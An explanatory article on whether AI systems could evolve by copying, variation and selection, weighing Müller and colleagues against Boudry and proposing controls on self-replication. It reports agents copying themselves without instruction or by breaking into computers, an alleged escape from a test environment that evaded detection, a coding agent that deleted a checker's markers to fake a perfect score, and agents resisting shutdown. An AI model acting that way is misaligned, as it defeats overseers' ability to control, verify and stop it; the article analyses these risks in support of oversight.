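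Müller and colleagues also think that breeding itself can go wrong. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers select for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect their control over the animals. Developers, however, select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and the computers are no harder to control even though they easily beat every grandmaster. The example shows that ability in one field needn't bring a desire to escape. But a chess program can plan only moves on a board. The example is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet, because the skills that make them useful are also the ones they would need to escape.

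Imperfect control is a further problem because it favours agents that evade it. Suppose a clean-up program deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying agents but only half of a rare variant, which starts as one agent in 10,000. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary agents by 50. If the survivors multiply between sweeps, the variant makes up about 93% of the population after the third. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. This argument needs reproduction, because without copying, very few agents of either kind would remain after the third sweep.

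Boudry accepts this and thinks somebody will probably release such agents eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no final winner. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, although humans did hunt several large animals to extinction. The comparison with parasites is limited, however, because an AI system that could maintain its own hardware might not need people the way a parasite needs its host.

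### Do many breeders make an ecosystem?

Anyone can download, alter and pass on an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than farming. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacking computers.

Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who took them in many different directions. An AI model that criminals have adapted for attacks may be dangerous, but its purpose comes from the criminals. This distinction is reasonable and affects the remedy, though it doesn't make the model less harmful. Authorities can arrest a criminal or punish a company, but a self-spreading program has no owner to deter.

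Boudry published a shorter version of his criticism as a letter to the journal, and the exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If people then use it 100 million times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

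Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders have nearly always worked this way. Neither side's argument requires evolution, though, because the same numbers apply to a single model that a developer trains by gradient descent and never alters again.

Boudry also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. This describes well how developers build a model. It is less accurate once the model is on sale, because customers and companies choose between whole systems, and some of those systems disappear.

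### Copying and selection today

Gradient training now takes place inside several larger processes that involve copying. In most of them, people or their benchmarks still do the selecting.

| Process | What passes on | Source of variation | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | A network's parameters and training settings | Gradient steps and random changes to the settings | A program, using a score that engineers chose |
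| New versions of a commercial model | Code, data, methods and sometimes parameters | Developers' changes | Developers, then customers |
| Derivatives of open-weight models | All or some of the parameters | Further training and merging | Anyone who downloads them |
| Training on another model's outputs | Behaviour, by way of text or other data | Differences between the source models and imperfect imitation | Whoever chooses the data |
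| Agents that launch copies | Parameters, programs or instructions | Often none, unless something alters the copies | Whoever runs or deletes them |

In population-based training, a network can leave more copies only by scoring better than the others. Only the ranking matters, so sabotaging a rival would work as well as improving, but the networks normally can't affect one another's scores.

Customers' choices are closer to what Hendrycks had in mind. He predicted that people would become attached to charming systems and object to their removal. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, and many users protested. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. So a trait that users liked helped a model survive longer, and its successor acquired something similar, without the model having to plan any of this. It was also an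 ordinary case of a company giving customers what they wanted, and whether it was harmful depends on whether the attachment was good for them.

Derivatives of open-weight models form something like family trees. In *Model Evolution by Natural Selection*, Armstrong describes how people merge the variants that do best on a benchmark or that they enjoy using. The simplest kind of merge averages the parameters of two models. The parents usually descend from the same base model, much as animals can usually breed only with close relatives.

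Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes M2N2, a method that automates model breeding by evolving merged models. It combined a language model specialised in mathematics with one specialised in agentic tasks, and the merged model did well at both mathematics and a web shopping task. It also evolved a network that recognises handwritten digits, starting from random networks. This process is much more Darwinian than SGD because the models have two parents and compete to reproduce, but the researchers still chose the tests.

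Models can also inherit traits through text. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the numbers alone. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally did not appear when the two models had different base models.

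A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, which start at zero. Each model's answer to questions about numbers is *a* + *b*, and its fondness for owls is *a*. The teacher's *a* is then raised to 1, so its answer about numbers also becomes 1. The student learns by gradient descent to give the same answer. The gradient is the same for both of its parameters, so both end at 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's fondness for owls, although none of its training was about owls. A student with a different design might have no parameter that affects both numbers and owls, in which case it would learn only the numbers.

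This unintended inheritance isn't selection by itself, because a preference for owls doesn't make a model more likely to become a teacher. But if developers preferred to reuse text from models with a confident style, that style could spread from model to model, along with those models' other traits. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it could spread a harmful trait that gave no advantage of its own.

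### Agents that make copies

Companies now routinely run many copies of one model at once. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared intermediate findings, built on the promising ones, and in about 88 hours reached a proposed solution in which a flow breaks down in finite time under a smooth outside force. They took another 17 hours to verify it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The intermediate findings had descendants, in a sense, but an agent that made a good finding wasn't necessarily copied more as a result.

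In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which other agents replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, and experiments in which agents broke into computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution but makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. According to The Brighter Side of News, their April paper had said that known agents weren't capable of full self-replication. The two statements may be compatible if "full" means that the copies can also keep themselves running.

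A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in which a system using OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The reader said the system set up many short-lived environments to avoid detection, and described its actions as self-preservation and replication strategies that served its task. If that is right, the incident illustrates the instrumental route. It would become Darwinian only if the copies differed, passed on their differences and multiplied at different rates.

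### Populations of language-model agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model rewrite the agent's program, and tests the new version. In its developers' experiments, the share of real software bugs that the best agent could fix rose from 20% to 50%. Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce.

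Boudry seems right about who does the selecting, but that didn't prevent cheating. The developers also tried to breed agents that wouldn't falsely report using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false reports. Exploiting this flaw in the check didn't require escaping or outwitting a rival, and a single network in reinforcement learning could have done the same.

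In another experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tested whether competition makes language-model agents selfish. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which each could give resources to another, who received twice the amount. The agents knew something about how their partners had behaved. In each generation the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative, but those based on GPT-4o did not.

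The same selection rule therefore led to different results, depending on the model and the starting strategies. This counts against the idea that competition always produces selfish agents. It doesn't refute Hendrycks, though, because he expected AI systems to cooperate with one another and worried about how they would treat people, who took no part in this game.

### Faster search for the wrong thing

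Lo and Zhao provide a mathematical model that separates the danger of selection from the danger of a flawed score. Each individual chooses action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation, the environment favours *a* with probability *p*, and only those who chose the successful action reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if *f* equals *p*. Otherwise, the growth it loses in each generation is, on a logarithmic scale,

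$$R = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

If *p* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.5, *R* is about 0.19, so the lineage typically falls behind the best one by about 18% per generation.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing the gap. Darwinian selection only spreads individuals who already behave well, so it can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. Lamarckian evolution also passes on what individuals learn. In "agent-directed" evolution, individuals try out several variants of themselves and keep the one that scores best. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest.

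Now suppose the evaluator is wrong and gives the best score to an *f* of 0.6. Agent-directed search quickly reaches 0.6 and stays there, where *R* is still about 0.09. Trying more variants only makes it reach 0.6 sooner. Selection can eventually correct the mistake, because it depends on which individuals actually reproduce. But if only one individual in a million has the right behaviour, its lineage needs about 150 generations to become as numerous as the rest.

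In this model, the flawed evaluator causes the damage and Darwinian selection corrects it. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because selection favours whatever behaviour leaves the most offspring. That helps people only if the systems that spread are the ones that do what people want. A flawed score and a market that spreads the wrong systems are separate problems, so fixing one wouldn't fix the other.

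*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes another problem that doesn't need a population or competitors. As an agent changes its model, memory or tools, it may develop faults that were absent when people first tested it.

### Controls on copying

Müller and colleagues want to interrupt the cycle of copying, variation and selection. The Brighter Side of News lists their main proposals. AI systems would need human approval before deploying or hosting themselves. Developers would record and review the origin of merges and adapters (small sets of added parameters). Routine testing would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

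Complete control looks unrealistic for open-weight models because many people already have the files. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves is more practical, and Boudry supports one even though he thinks the danger is further off.

Regulators would also need a way to recognise an evolving system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

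1. The system can make copies or start new instances without help.
2. Its instructions, memories, tools or parameters persist in later versions.
3. Something changes them, such as further training, merging or self-modification.
4. Rewards, benchmarks, sales or the evasion of controls favour some versions over others.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

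SGD on a single network has the second and third properties, but by itself it can't make copies or favour one version over another. The Darwin Gödel Machine has persistence, variation and selection, though its agents reproduce only when the researchers' program picks them. An agent that could rent its own servers, alter its copies and pay for them with its earnings would have all five properties.

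Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to sign each variant so that they could revoke it. These rules address reproduction, so they would do little about a model that games its grader. Rana and Singh also propose shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions, which could catch an agent that resists being turned off only because it has a task to finish.
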